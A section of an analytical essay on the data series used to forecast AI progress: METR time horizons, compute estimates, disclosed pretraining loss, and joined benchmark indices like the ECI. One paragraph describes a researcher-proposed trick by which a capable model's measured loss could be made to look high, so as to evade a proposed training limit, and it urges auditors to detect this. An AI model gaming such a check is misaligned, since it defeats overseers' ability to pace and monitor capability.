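Moss had run into much the same obstacle nine months earlier. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. METR's curve doesn't account for how much harder some tasks are than others that take people equally long, and a model that must succeed on 80% of tasks has to handle some of the hard ones. Moss says his intervals are too narrow because he lacked the raw data on human times and had to treat task lengths as exact. METR's alternative curves, by contrast, mostly raise the 80% horizon, by up to a factor of two. Part of the disagreement is over whether "80%" should refer to a typical task or a random one. Until people agree on that, the 50% series is safer to use. Moss thinks the error makes little difference to forecasts, about a year at most, because it shifts the level of the trend but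 not the slope.

### Which changes were repairable

Sorted into the kinds of damage that this subject keeps producing, the history of the series looks like this.

| Date | Change | Kind of damage | What makes repair possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | METR skips some releases | Gap | Running those models later, while they remain available |
| January 2026 | Version 1.1 changes the tasks | Break in scale, with overlap | Horizons for older models under both versions |
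| March 2026 | METR removes the penalty from the fit | Revision | Stored results of every run |
| May 2026 | The strongest models outgrow the tasks | Saturation | Longer tasks |
| May to November 2026 | No new estimates | Gap, with saturation | Running the models of that period on longer tasks |
| November 2026 | TH2 adds much longer tasks | Possible break in scale | Models that have attempted both sets |

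The skipped models did the least harm, because anyone can still draw the trend without Grok 4.3. January's change of tasks left no readings missing, but it moved the estimated growth rate more than any other event in the table. It would have badly misled people if METR had not recalculated the older models' time horizons.

Stored data made the cheap repairs possible. METR publishes its analysis code and the results of its runs, so Nguyen and Fithian could rebuild the chart and improve on it without paying to test any models. Keeping a table of passes and failures costs very little. If METR had kept only the published horizons, it would have had to retest the old models to correct the March error, and companies might have withdrawn some of them by then.

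Stored results cannot make up for tasks that METR never ran. Reanalysis cannot show how Opus 4.6 would have done on a 60-hour problem, which is why its interval stayed wide through the refitting. Outsiders cannot run the missing tests either, because METR keeps most of its tasks private so that they do not leak into training data. If METR stopped testing, nobody else could continue the series on the same tasks unless METR shared them.

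## The records of training compute and pretraining loss

Outsiders cannot continue METR's series, but they can keep a record of training compute, because anyone who knows a few facts about how a company trained a model can estimate how many operations the training took. Epoch AI compiles its record this way. It doesn't need access to the models, and it can estimate a 2022 model's training compute as easily in 2026 as in 2022, so a gap in the record would do almost no harm. But the record depends on companies publishing those facts, and the leading companies now publish far fewer than they did in 2020.

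### Two ways to count operations

If a company discloses the size of a model and of its training data, the estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments of the training text. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, so the total is about six operations per parameter for each token.

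If the company discloses its hardware instead, the estimate is

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that they reach in practice, often 30 to 50%.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, to estimate its training compute by both methods. Meta trained the model's 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 4.05×10¹¹ × 1.56×10¹³, or 3.8×10²⁵ operations. Meta also reported using 30.84 million chip-hours, on chips with a peak speed of about 9.89×10¹⁴ operations a second. With 3,600 seconds in an hour and a utilization of 40%, that comes to 4.4×10²⁵ operations. The two estimates differ by about 16%, which is small for a quantity that grows severalfold a year.

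In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that training compute for frontier models was growing four to five times a year. Over three years, fourfold growth multiplies compute by 64 and fivefold growth by 125. That range is narrow, given that the estimate for a single model can be wrong by a factor of three or more. This is because the record covers more than a decade, so random errors in individual estimates mostly average out, although any bias shared by all the estimates would remain.

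### Readings that continued while their quality fell

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its training data and its total compute, about 3.1×10²³ operations. OpenAI withheld all three from its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety, and most leading companies have since become similarly secretive. Epoch AI kept adding to its record with estimates based on leaks, executives' remarks, what it knew of a company's hardware and, for some models, benchmark scores, which it compared with the scores of models whose compute was public. It labels each estimate by how far off it might be, from a factor of about 3 for "confident" estimates to about 30 for "speculative" ones.

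The record therefore has no gap and its unit never changed, but the recent readings come from a different method than the early ones. Estimating compute from benchmark scores requires assuming how much compute a given score takes, so a forecaster cannot use the estimate to find that out. And if a company discovers a way to train a good model with less compute, the estimate will be too high.

Something like this seems to have happened with Claude. In early December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, wrote on X that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that he put most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, below 10²⁶ operations each. For comparison, fourfold annual growth from Llama 3.1 405B would have reached about 6×10²⁶ by mid-2026.

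Epoch AI can't use the correction to revise individual readings, because it gives only an upper limit for an unnamed majority of models. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as pretraining. But a reply to that post points out that "most" still allows for Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Anthropic presumably has the true numbers and could fix its part of the record with a short table.

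### A bias that starts partway through

An error that starts partway through a record distorts the growth rate, whereas a constant error cancels out. Suppose true compute grows fourfold a year for six years, and the estimates are accurate for the first four years but three times too high for the last two. This is equivalent to an uncorrected change of test, so the earlier formula for the excess slope, 6τ(1 − τ)δ/n, applies. The error is 1.58 doublings (δ) and starts two-thirds of the way (τ) through a six-year record (n), so the excess is 0.35 doublings a year, and compute appears to grow 5.1-fold a year instead of fourfold.

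Companies became secretive by degrees, so an error that builds up gradually may be more realistic. If it grows by d doublings a year from the point τ onwards, the least-squares slope is too high by

d × (1 − τ)² × (1 + 2τ)

An error that is present from the start (τ = 0) adds all of d to the slope, and one that starts halfway through adds half of it. If the error grows to a factor of three over the last two years of the six-year record, d is 0.79 doublings a year and the slope over the whole record is too high by 0.21 doublings a year.

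| Error in the estimates | Apparent annual growth, all six years | Apparent annual growth, last two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0× | 4.0× |
| Three times too high throughout the last two years | 5.1× | 4.0× |
| Rising from nothing to three times too high over the last two years | 4.6× | 6.9× |

The gradual error distorts the long-run trend less but distorts the recent rate far more, and a forecaster looking for a speedup relies on the recent rate. The error could not be detected from the readings themselves. Its effect on Epoch AI's growth estimate depends on whether the overestimated models were among the largest of their time, because the largest models determine the frontier trend. McCandlish's statement does not establish whether they were.

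### A record kept inside OpenAI

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a series of measurements that outsiders could not have compiled. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well 13 of the company's models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predict a fixed body of text after pretraining. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards success.

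Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains pretraining loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" and takes the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 50% gives 0.69, and 25% gives 1.39. The loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the average of these values over every token in the test text. A lower loss is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. At those losses, the typical probability assigned to the correct next token is 37%, 40% and 47% respectively.

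The test text comes from OpenAI's unpublished code. If the text were public, later models might have seen it in training and would score well by remembering it. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among the people who trained that model, quotes one of them calling the internal codebase "a very good held out" for this reason. Every model predicts the same text, so if the text is unusually easy or hard, all the readings shift in the same direction and the effect mostly cancels out when they are compared. If each model had been tested on a different text, no two readings would have been on the same scale.

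*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two joined straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute and data, would suggest a slowdown.

The first of those lines describes the years before 2026 poorly. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out only months apart, and then hardly moved. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes how little separates GPT-4 from GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. So the factor of seven compares the pace of 2026 with the average of one large early drop and a long plateau.

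Forecasts depend on the baseline period used to measure the pace of improvement. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in about five months at the 2026 pace, but would take more than three years at the earlier pace. At the average pace from GPT-3.5 to the 0.76 model, a fall of 0.23 in about four years, it would take 15 months.

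### Other explanations for the bend

The bend might reflect faster research, perhaps because AI now does some of it, in which case the new pace could continue or even increase. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes a more mundane null hypothesis, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated ideas and computing power within a few months. OpenAI can only catch up once, so under this hypothesis the pace should drop back, and the 15-month figure is a better guide to future progress than the five-month one.

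Both explanations fit OpenAI's readings equally well. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute in place of dates, which would help a great deal in telling them apart. If the 2026 models lie on the old curve of loss against compute, OpenAI simply trained bigger models, and if they lie below it, the methods improved. OpenAI has not published those compute figures, and this gap in the compute record makes the loss record harder to interpret.

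A second company's loss record also helps, because the two lost years were specific to OpenAI. In reply to Pachocki, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published one in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The record ends with three unreleased models, and 机器之心 reports that the last, from November, has a sharply lower loss. This is some evidence against a cause peculiar to OpenAI, but it comes from a single model.

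The measurement itself could be misleading, because loss is an average per token and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 1,000. If its tokenizer, the software that divides the text, splits the passage into 1,100 tokens, the loss per token is 0.91. If it splits the passage into 1,250, the loss per token is 0.80, though the model predicts the passage no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes them look better on this measure. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would solve the problem.

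OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o in 2024 and may not have corrected for the change. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to split text into fewer tokens. This would raise the loss per token and could hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but the tokenizer change can't explain a fall two years later.

Changes in training data are a more serious worry. A company that adds more code to the training mix will get a lower loss on code, even if the model is no better at anything else. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on each combination of yearly methods and yearly datasets from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten simple benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed text because, they wrote, the training data differed. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models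 had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If OpenAI's progress was similar, most of it came from changes in data, which make loss on a fixed text hard to interpret. However, performance in mathematics also improved greatly as the loss fell, so the fall was probably not due only to a shift towards code.

### When the owner decides what to publish

OpenAI's series may have no gaps inside the company, but outsiders had no figures for about four years and then got them all in one day. Throughout 2024 and 2025, outsiders argued about whether pretraining had stalled. OpenAI had figures that would have largely settled the question for its own models, but they weren't public, so outside forecasters couldn't use them in 2025.

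Publication may also be selective. Pachocki writes that the decision to publish "took some consideration" because competitors can see from the figures where OpenAI stands. The same concern will apply to each new reading. A company can release its record when the results are striking or when it wants to influence policy, and stop when they are embarrassing. Forecasters can use the 13 published readings, but they can't rely on OpenAI to publish more.

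Pachocki also proposes that companies agree not to train models below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor them better. Such limits would give companies a reason both to publish their loss figures regularly and to distort them. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe a crude way to make a very capable model's loss look high. The model could do without the letter Z, but if it gave Z zero probability, its measured loss would be infinite. They expect subtler versions of this trick and want auditors to look for them. They also think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test text for all the leading companies.

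Outside inspections do not always give forecasters usable data. METR assessed Anthropic's pace of progress in the autumn of 2026, and most of the staff involved judged that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that the public got this judgment without the evidence. Forecasters cannot extend a trend line from the judgment alone. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose something closer to a series, in which companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute between research, customers and other uses, and an independent auditor checks the figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a first snapshot of that kind and a plan to give outside evaluators access to internal data.

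### What inputs can and cannot predict

Compute and pretraining loss both describe what goes into a finished AI system. Loss is a result of compute, data and method, but it comes before reinforcement learning. Kaplan's reply shows how much a finished system's abilities can change while its loss stays the same. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) relays the figures below, which compare OpenAI models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI.

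| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The loss barely changed from GPT-4o to o3, but the score rose by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but the second-lowest score. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

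The two kinds of series also changed pace at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, about when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's loss was then in the middle of its plateau, so anyone forecasting from loss alone would have missed the speedup. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that loss bent sharply in 2026 without a similar bend in the ECI. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output tokens, such as those they spend on reasoning. Loss is measured one token at a time, so it would miss such differences.

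Compute is one step further back, and its link to capability depends on algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much a company gets out of each operation. Forecasters often combine the two as

growth in effective compute = growth in compute × growth in efficiency

If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. If compute growth then drops to twofold and efficiency growth rises to sixfold, effective compute still grows twelvefold, but someone forecasting from the compute record alone would wrongly predict a slowdown.

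Efficiency is by far the less certain factor. Patel and Han's results imply gains of about 1.9-fold a year, while an estimate based on joined benchmarks is about sixfold. Over two years, the accumulated gains would differ by a factor of ten. Part of the difference may be due to the scale of training, since Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Individual companies can also differ widely from any average. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the compute.

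Input series give forecasters advance notice that capability series do not. Companies build data centres before they train models in them, and Epoch AI (2026) tracks the construction through satellite images and permits. A forecaster can therefore say something about the compute available in 2028 without extending a trend line. Loss also gives some notice, though less, because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Time horizons and the ECI can be measured only once there is a model to test, but they include gains from every source, including sources nobody was tracking.

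An accurate compute record would also help to explain why capabilities rose. A rise that came from higher spending will slow when companies run short of money or electricity, but one that came from better methods may not. McCandlish's correction means that methods explain more of the rise than outsiders' estimates implied. If outsiders overestimated a Claude model's compute threefold, they also underestimated its efficiency threefold.

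## Joining many benchmarks into one long series

Evaluators mostly rely on benchmarks to measure what a finished model can do, and benchmarks quickly stop being useful. Even with an unlimited budget, an evaluator probably couldn't get decades of readings from one AI test. One possible reply to the argument for stable series is therefore that no single test has to last if someone can join short-lived tests into one long series.

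Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation across 60 widely used text benchmarks. For each one they took the gap between the best score and the fifth best, and divided it by the gap's standard error to get a ratio R. Their index is

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The measure is near 1 when the top five models score too closely to tell apart. It was at least 0.7, the study's threshold for high, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks. The share of benchmarks at or above that threshold was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Keeping the questions secret made little difference, though only eight of the benchmarks did so.

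The "nearly half" figure is uncertain because it depends on how the team treats large tests. They count a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100, so that a few enormous tests do not dominate the results. If the best model scores 95% on such a test and the fifth best scores 93%, the index is 0.70 and the test counts as highly saturated. If all 10,000 questions were counted, the same two scores would be almost six standard errors apart and the index would be practically zero. Changing this setting moved most benchmarks into a different category, although their ranking stayed much the same. The index can also be high when the leading models all have similarly low scores, in which case the scores of later models may spread out again.

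Many benchmarks give useful readings for only a couple of years, which is a short record for estimating a growth rate.

### One scale for 38 benchmarks

The method behind the ECI comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, assumes that one number can describe a model's capability and that two numbers can describe a benchmark:

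score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. When α is large, the benchmark goes from nearly impossible to nearly solved over a short range of capability. METR's success curve has the same shape, but METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes people. Ho and colleagues instead estimate difficulty from the scores, much as school testers do when they link two versions of a test.

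The team had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores, usually within seconds. Because the scores already exist, whoever compiles the index doesn't have to run any models and spends very little money.

The equation doesn't fix the scale. The predicted scores stay the same if you add 5 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore use WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, as a fixed reference, and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On their scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Choosing another reference benchmark changed the results very little.

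The ECI uses the same method but fixes the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so they have no error bars in Epoch AI's data. GPT-4 scores 126.2, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1.

From 2023 to 2025, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times, dropping benchmarks at random each time. The median estimate was 0.54 a year, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. This is the best evidence that the trend did not depend on any particular benchmark. The starting date mattered more, since including the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the rate to 0.42.

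To give the units some meaning, the team compared capabilities with METR's time horizons and fitted

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The formula gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 4 minutes, close to METR's figure, and GPT-5 about 181 minutes, compared with METR's 137. It accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with typically 62% for single benchmarks that had enough data to compare. At 0.55 units a year, horizons would grow 7.6-fold annually, doubling about every four months, although the main text of the paper rounds this to five.

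### Why the benchmarks need models in common

Suppose there are two benchmarks, Old and New, and three models, P, Q and R, released in that order. For simplicity, suppose also that both benchmarks have a slope of 1 and Old has a difficulty of 0. A model then scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 73% when its capability is one unit higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower.

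| | Score on Old | Score on New |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 50% | not tested |
| Model Q | 73% | 27% |
| Model R | not tested | 50% |

P has a capability of 0 and Q has a capability of 1. Q's capability is one unit below New's difficulty, so New has a difficulty of 2. R scores 50% on New, so R has a capability of 2. Progress has been steady at one unit per model.

Without Q's score on New, we know only that R's capability equals New's difficulty, and nothing determines that difficulty. R's capability could be 0 (the same as P's), 2 or 5, and each value would fit the three remaining scores perfectly. The software would still produce a result. Ho and colleagues' version includes a small penalty on large values, and with nothing else to go on, a penalty like this would favour the value closest to zero, which puts R level with P. Someone who saw only the finished chart would conclude that progress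 had stopped.

One common model is enough only if New's slope is known. If the slope is 2 instead of 1, Q's 27% puts New's difficulty at 1.5, so R has improved on Q by half a unit instead of a whole one. Finding the slope takes a second common model of different ability. If P scores 12% on New, the slope is 1 and R's improvement is still one unit. If P scores 5%, the slope is 1.9 and R's ability is about 1.5. Lowering an old model's score by seven percentage points, on a test far too hard for it, therefore roughly halves the measured progress from Q to R.

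This is the same offset and stretch problem as before. Joining benchmarks still requires overlap, and it depends heavily on scores near the bottom of new tests and near the top of old ones, where a few questions can matter a lot. Ho and colleagues dropped every model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, and found more outliers when they relaxed the rule. They also think they have overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any model does well on them yet.

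An organisation that publishes an index can therefore drop any single benchmark, but it needs someone to keep testing the same models on several benchmarks. Much of that testing is currently done outside Epoch AI by people who run benchmarks for their own purposes and haven't committed to continuing for forecasters. Their prompts and scaffolds also differ. If many of them stopped testing older models at about the same time, the index could keep adding readings while the link between its earlier and later parts became steadily less reliable.

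### How soon an index can reveal a faster pace

Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data in which models began improving twice as fast at a chosen date. A typical run had 600 models and 30 benchmarks over ten years, with each model tested on a quarter of the benchmarks. The program fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models and reported an acceleration if the slope after the bend was sufficiently larger than the slope before it. With moderate noise, it detected the change within two to three months. Noise affected detection time more than anything else, and raising it from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

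The program also raised many false alarms. In artificial data with no acceleration, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If the pace doubled in 10 out of 100 periods and the program caught every one, it would also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90, so less than a quarter of its alarms would be right. The team recommends using an alarm as a prompt for further investigation.

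In the real data, the program detected the spring 2024 speedup already seen in the ECI. The growth rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95, just below the team's threshold of 2.

The simulated conditions were also more favourable than real ones, because new benchmarks arrived with steadily rising difficulty and the scores followed the same equation that the program used to analyse them. A real index would probably need longer than two to three months, or more readings.

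### Four measures and one short early record

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the same speedup in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

Epoch AI compared eight curves: a straight line, a line that could bend once, a line that steepens very gradually, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, a hyperbola, and a pair of lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for all others. A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the early readings, predicted the later ones, then added one more reading to the early group and repeated the process. The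 main score was the average error over the following six months.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit those three best, with reasoning models making a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast as the others. When Epoch AI reanalyzed the ECI with data up to September 2026, it estimated that reasoning models were improving by 14 points a year and non-reasoning models by 6.

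Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the study could not determine a single growth rate. The validation fitted the curves without the later readings, but the people who chose the curves had already seen those readings. Nobody in early 2024 would have thought to fit a separate line for reasoning models. The three measures are also not three fully independent confirmations, because MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and the mock olympiad-qualifying test behind the mathematics index are among the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues joined.

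WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line predicted it best. Progress on it may really have been steady, since models get five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and companies have not concentrated their training on working under such limits. But the series has only about a year of readings from before reasoning models arrived, so Epoch AI had little statistical power to detect a break. The first forecasts in the WeirdML validation start from January 2025, four months after the first reasoning model came out, so none of them tested whether a curve could have predicted the change.

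Here missing early readings have damaged a conclusion even though the scale did not change, as the strong form of the thesis predicts. The damage can be at least partly repaired by running more old models on the benchmark. WeirdML did not appear until January 2025, so its existing early readings must have been produced this way. For 2023, this would be easiest with models whose weights are public, such as Llama 2-70B. However, Llama 2-70B's ECI of 113.6 was well below GPT-4's, so those readings would be of little use for tracking the frontier.

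### A jump or a steeper slope at Anthropic

The most debated acceleration of late 2026 comes from an index that outsiders cannot rebuild. That index is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks and unreleased models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to examine this and other internal data while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR accepts no payment for such work, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

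METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) finds that the pace of progress roughly doubled. The public evidence for this is that AECI scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8.

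The choice of analysis affects the estimate about as much as random error does. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that the estimate may have fallen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

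A separate dispute is whether Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic produced in the spring of 2026, was a single large step or an early sign of a faster pace. By the company's own estimate, the model scored 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only about one point above the trend.

The round numbers below show why one strong model cannot tell us whether progress jumped, sped up or did both. They are the total gains since October 2025 under three histories, given an old pace of 14 points a year. In the first, a 6-point jump comes at month six and the old pace continues. In the second, the pace doubles in October 2025 and there is no jump. In the third, the same jump comes at month six and the pace is 1.6 times the old one from then on.

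| Months since October 2025 | Jump only | Steeper slope only | Jump, then steeper slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 13.0 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| 9 | 16.5 | 21.0 | 18.6 |
| 12 | 20.0 | 28.0 | 24.2 |

At month six, the three histories are within a point of each other. A single reading at month nine could not reliably separate them either, because the public ECI scores of the strongest recent models are uncertain by about ±3 points. Yet the three histories lead to forecasts of 14, 28 and 22 points for the following year.

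More readings after the jump help a great deal. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) that someone who saw only the public models could have argued that the trend jumped once at Mythos and did not otherwise change. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR was able to include, do not fit that explanation. Including them also raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

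A mixture of a one-time jump and a steeper slope remains possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give Mythos time to affect Anthropic's research, raised the figure to 1.69. These are fits by eye and by AI to a handful of noisy points, but METR's interval is also wide enough to include them.

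nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments begun that year, accepts the bend but doubts the explanation. OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's bend came in late 2025 and was about the same size. Each company has therefore sped up once, and the second speedup may simply be the first one reaching Anthropic late.

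Epoch AI's public scores give some support to this account. Anthropic's best models gained 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, they gained 22.4 points a year, 1.7 times as much, though the uncertainty in Fable 5's score alone allows a rate anywhere from 18 to 27. Over much the same period, the best models across all companies improved at a steady 14 points a year. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* also reports outside estimates that put Mythos on trend on the public index.

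So the same model can be on trend or five months ahead, depending on which benchmarks go into the index and which companies' earlier models set the trend line. A forecaster interested in the whole industry should give the 1.9 less weight than the headlines did, at least until other companies' internal scores show a similar bend. Someone worried about what Anthropic will build next has better reason to use it.

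### Whether a point always means the same amount

All these comparisons of slopes assume that a one-point gain near the top of the scale is worth as much as one lower down. Lewis's objection to METR's chart, that AI capability has no unit like the degree Celsius, applies at least as strongly here. Ho and colleagues' equation shows the source of the problem.

On their scale, one extra unit multiplies a model's odds of a correct answer on WinoGrande by 2.7. The unit has this fixed meaning only because they assumed an S-shaped curve. If we replace each capability C with e^C and rewrite the equation to match, the predicted scores and the ranking of the models stay the same. But steady progress of 0.55 units a year becomes exponential growth of 73% a year, and we can't tell from the scores which description is right.

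A less tidy rescaling could even remove the 2024 bend, by counting each unit of capability above the level where the bend occurs as half a unit. The curve connecting capability to scores would then have a kink, which most people would think contrived, but the data don't require a smooth S-curve. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0 and 100% fitted just as well. Fithian found that METR's scale is uneven in much the same way.

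The best way to keep the choice of units from affecting a comparison is to compare models over the same part of the scale. Stretching the scale between 150 and 162 points would change the size of that interval, but not the time a company took to cross it. OpenAI went from 150.0 with GPT-5 to 161.7 with GPT-5.5 Pro in eight and a half months, and Anthropic went from 150.0 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 162.5 with Fable 5 in six and a half. The measured scores could be wrong, but Anthropic's faster time doesn't depend on the choice of units.

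We can use the same reasoning to test whether an uneven scale produced the bends. If the scale were stretched at some level, every company's models should appear to speed up on reaching it. OpenAI's bend came as its best scores rose from about 129 to 137. Anthropic's models passed through that range between June 2024 and February 2025 without a lasting change of pace, if nostalgebraist is right. Anthropic's own bend came at about 147, a level that OpenAI's models had passed in April 2025 while keeping to their straight line. An uneven scale would not easily explain either bend, but with so few models per company, this evidence is only suggestive.

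The reply is weaker when the claim is that progress is twice as fast as it was two years ago, because the two periods cover different parts of the scale and there may be no second company to compare. Forecasters can avoid the problem by predicting something other than a rate, such as the date when a model will first score 80% on a named benchmark.

Extending the line beyond today's best model is harder to defend. The upper part of the scale will depend on benchmarks that nobody has built yet, and dprkay suspects that the index may be biased towards straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to what current models can do. If many models were tested on both old and new benchmarks, the older models' scores would show how hard each new benchmark was, and designing benchmarks this way would do little harm. But if the older models all score close to zero on a new benchmark,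 its fitted difficulty depends much more on the assumed curve, and a straight line is weaker evidence that progress was steady.

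## How forecasts built on these series have fared

If long series improve forecasts, people who extend a trend should do better than people who answer the same question by judgment, and forecasters should do worse when part of the series is missing. The published scores of AI forecasts allow only rough comparisons of this kind, because most cover a year or two and many forecasters mix trend and judgment.

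### Which slope Cotra could have used

Cotra's January 2026 forecast predicted that horizons would rise from about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, to 24 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.5 came out about 13 months before the end of that year, so the forecast implies a doubling time of about 175 days. This is close to halfway between the long-run figure of 210 days and the 135 days that Greenblatt calculated in August 2025 for that year. The table shows what a forecaster would have predicted by starting from the same five hours and using a single doubling time throughout.

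| Slope | Doubling time (days) | Implied horizon at the end of 2026 (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend | 210 | 18 |
| 2024 only | 185 | 22 |
| Since 2023, METR's old task set | 165 | 26 |
| 2025 only | 135 | 38 |
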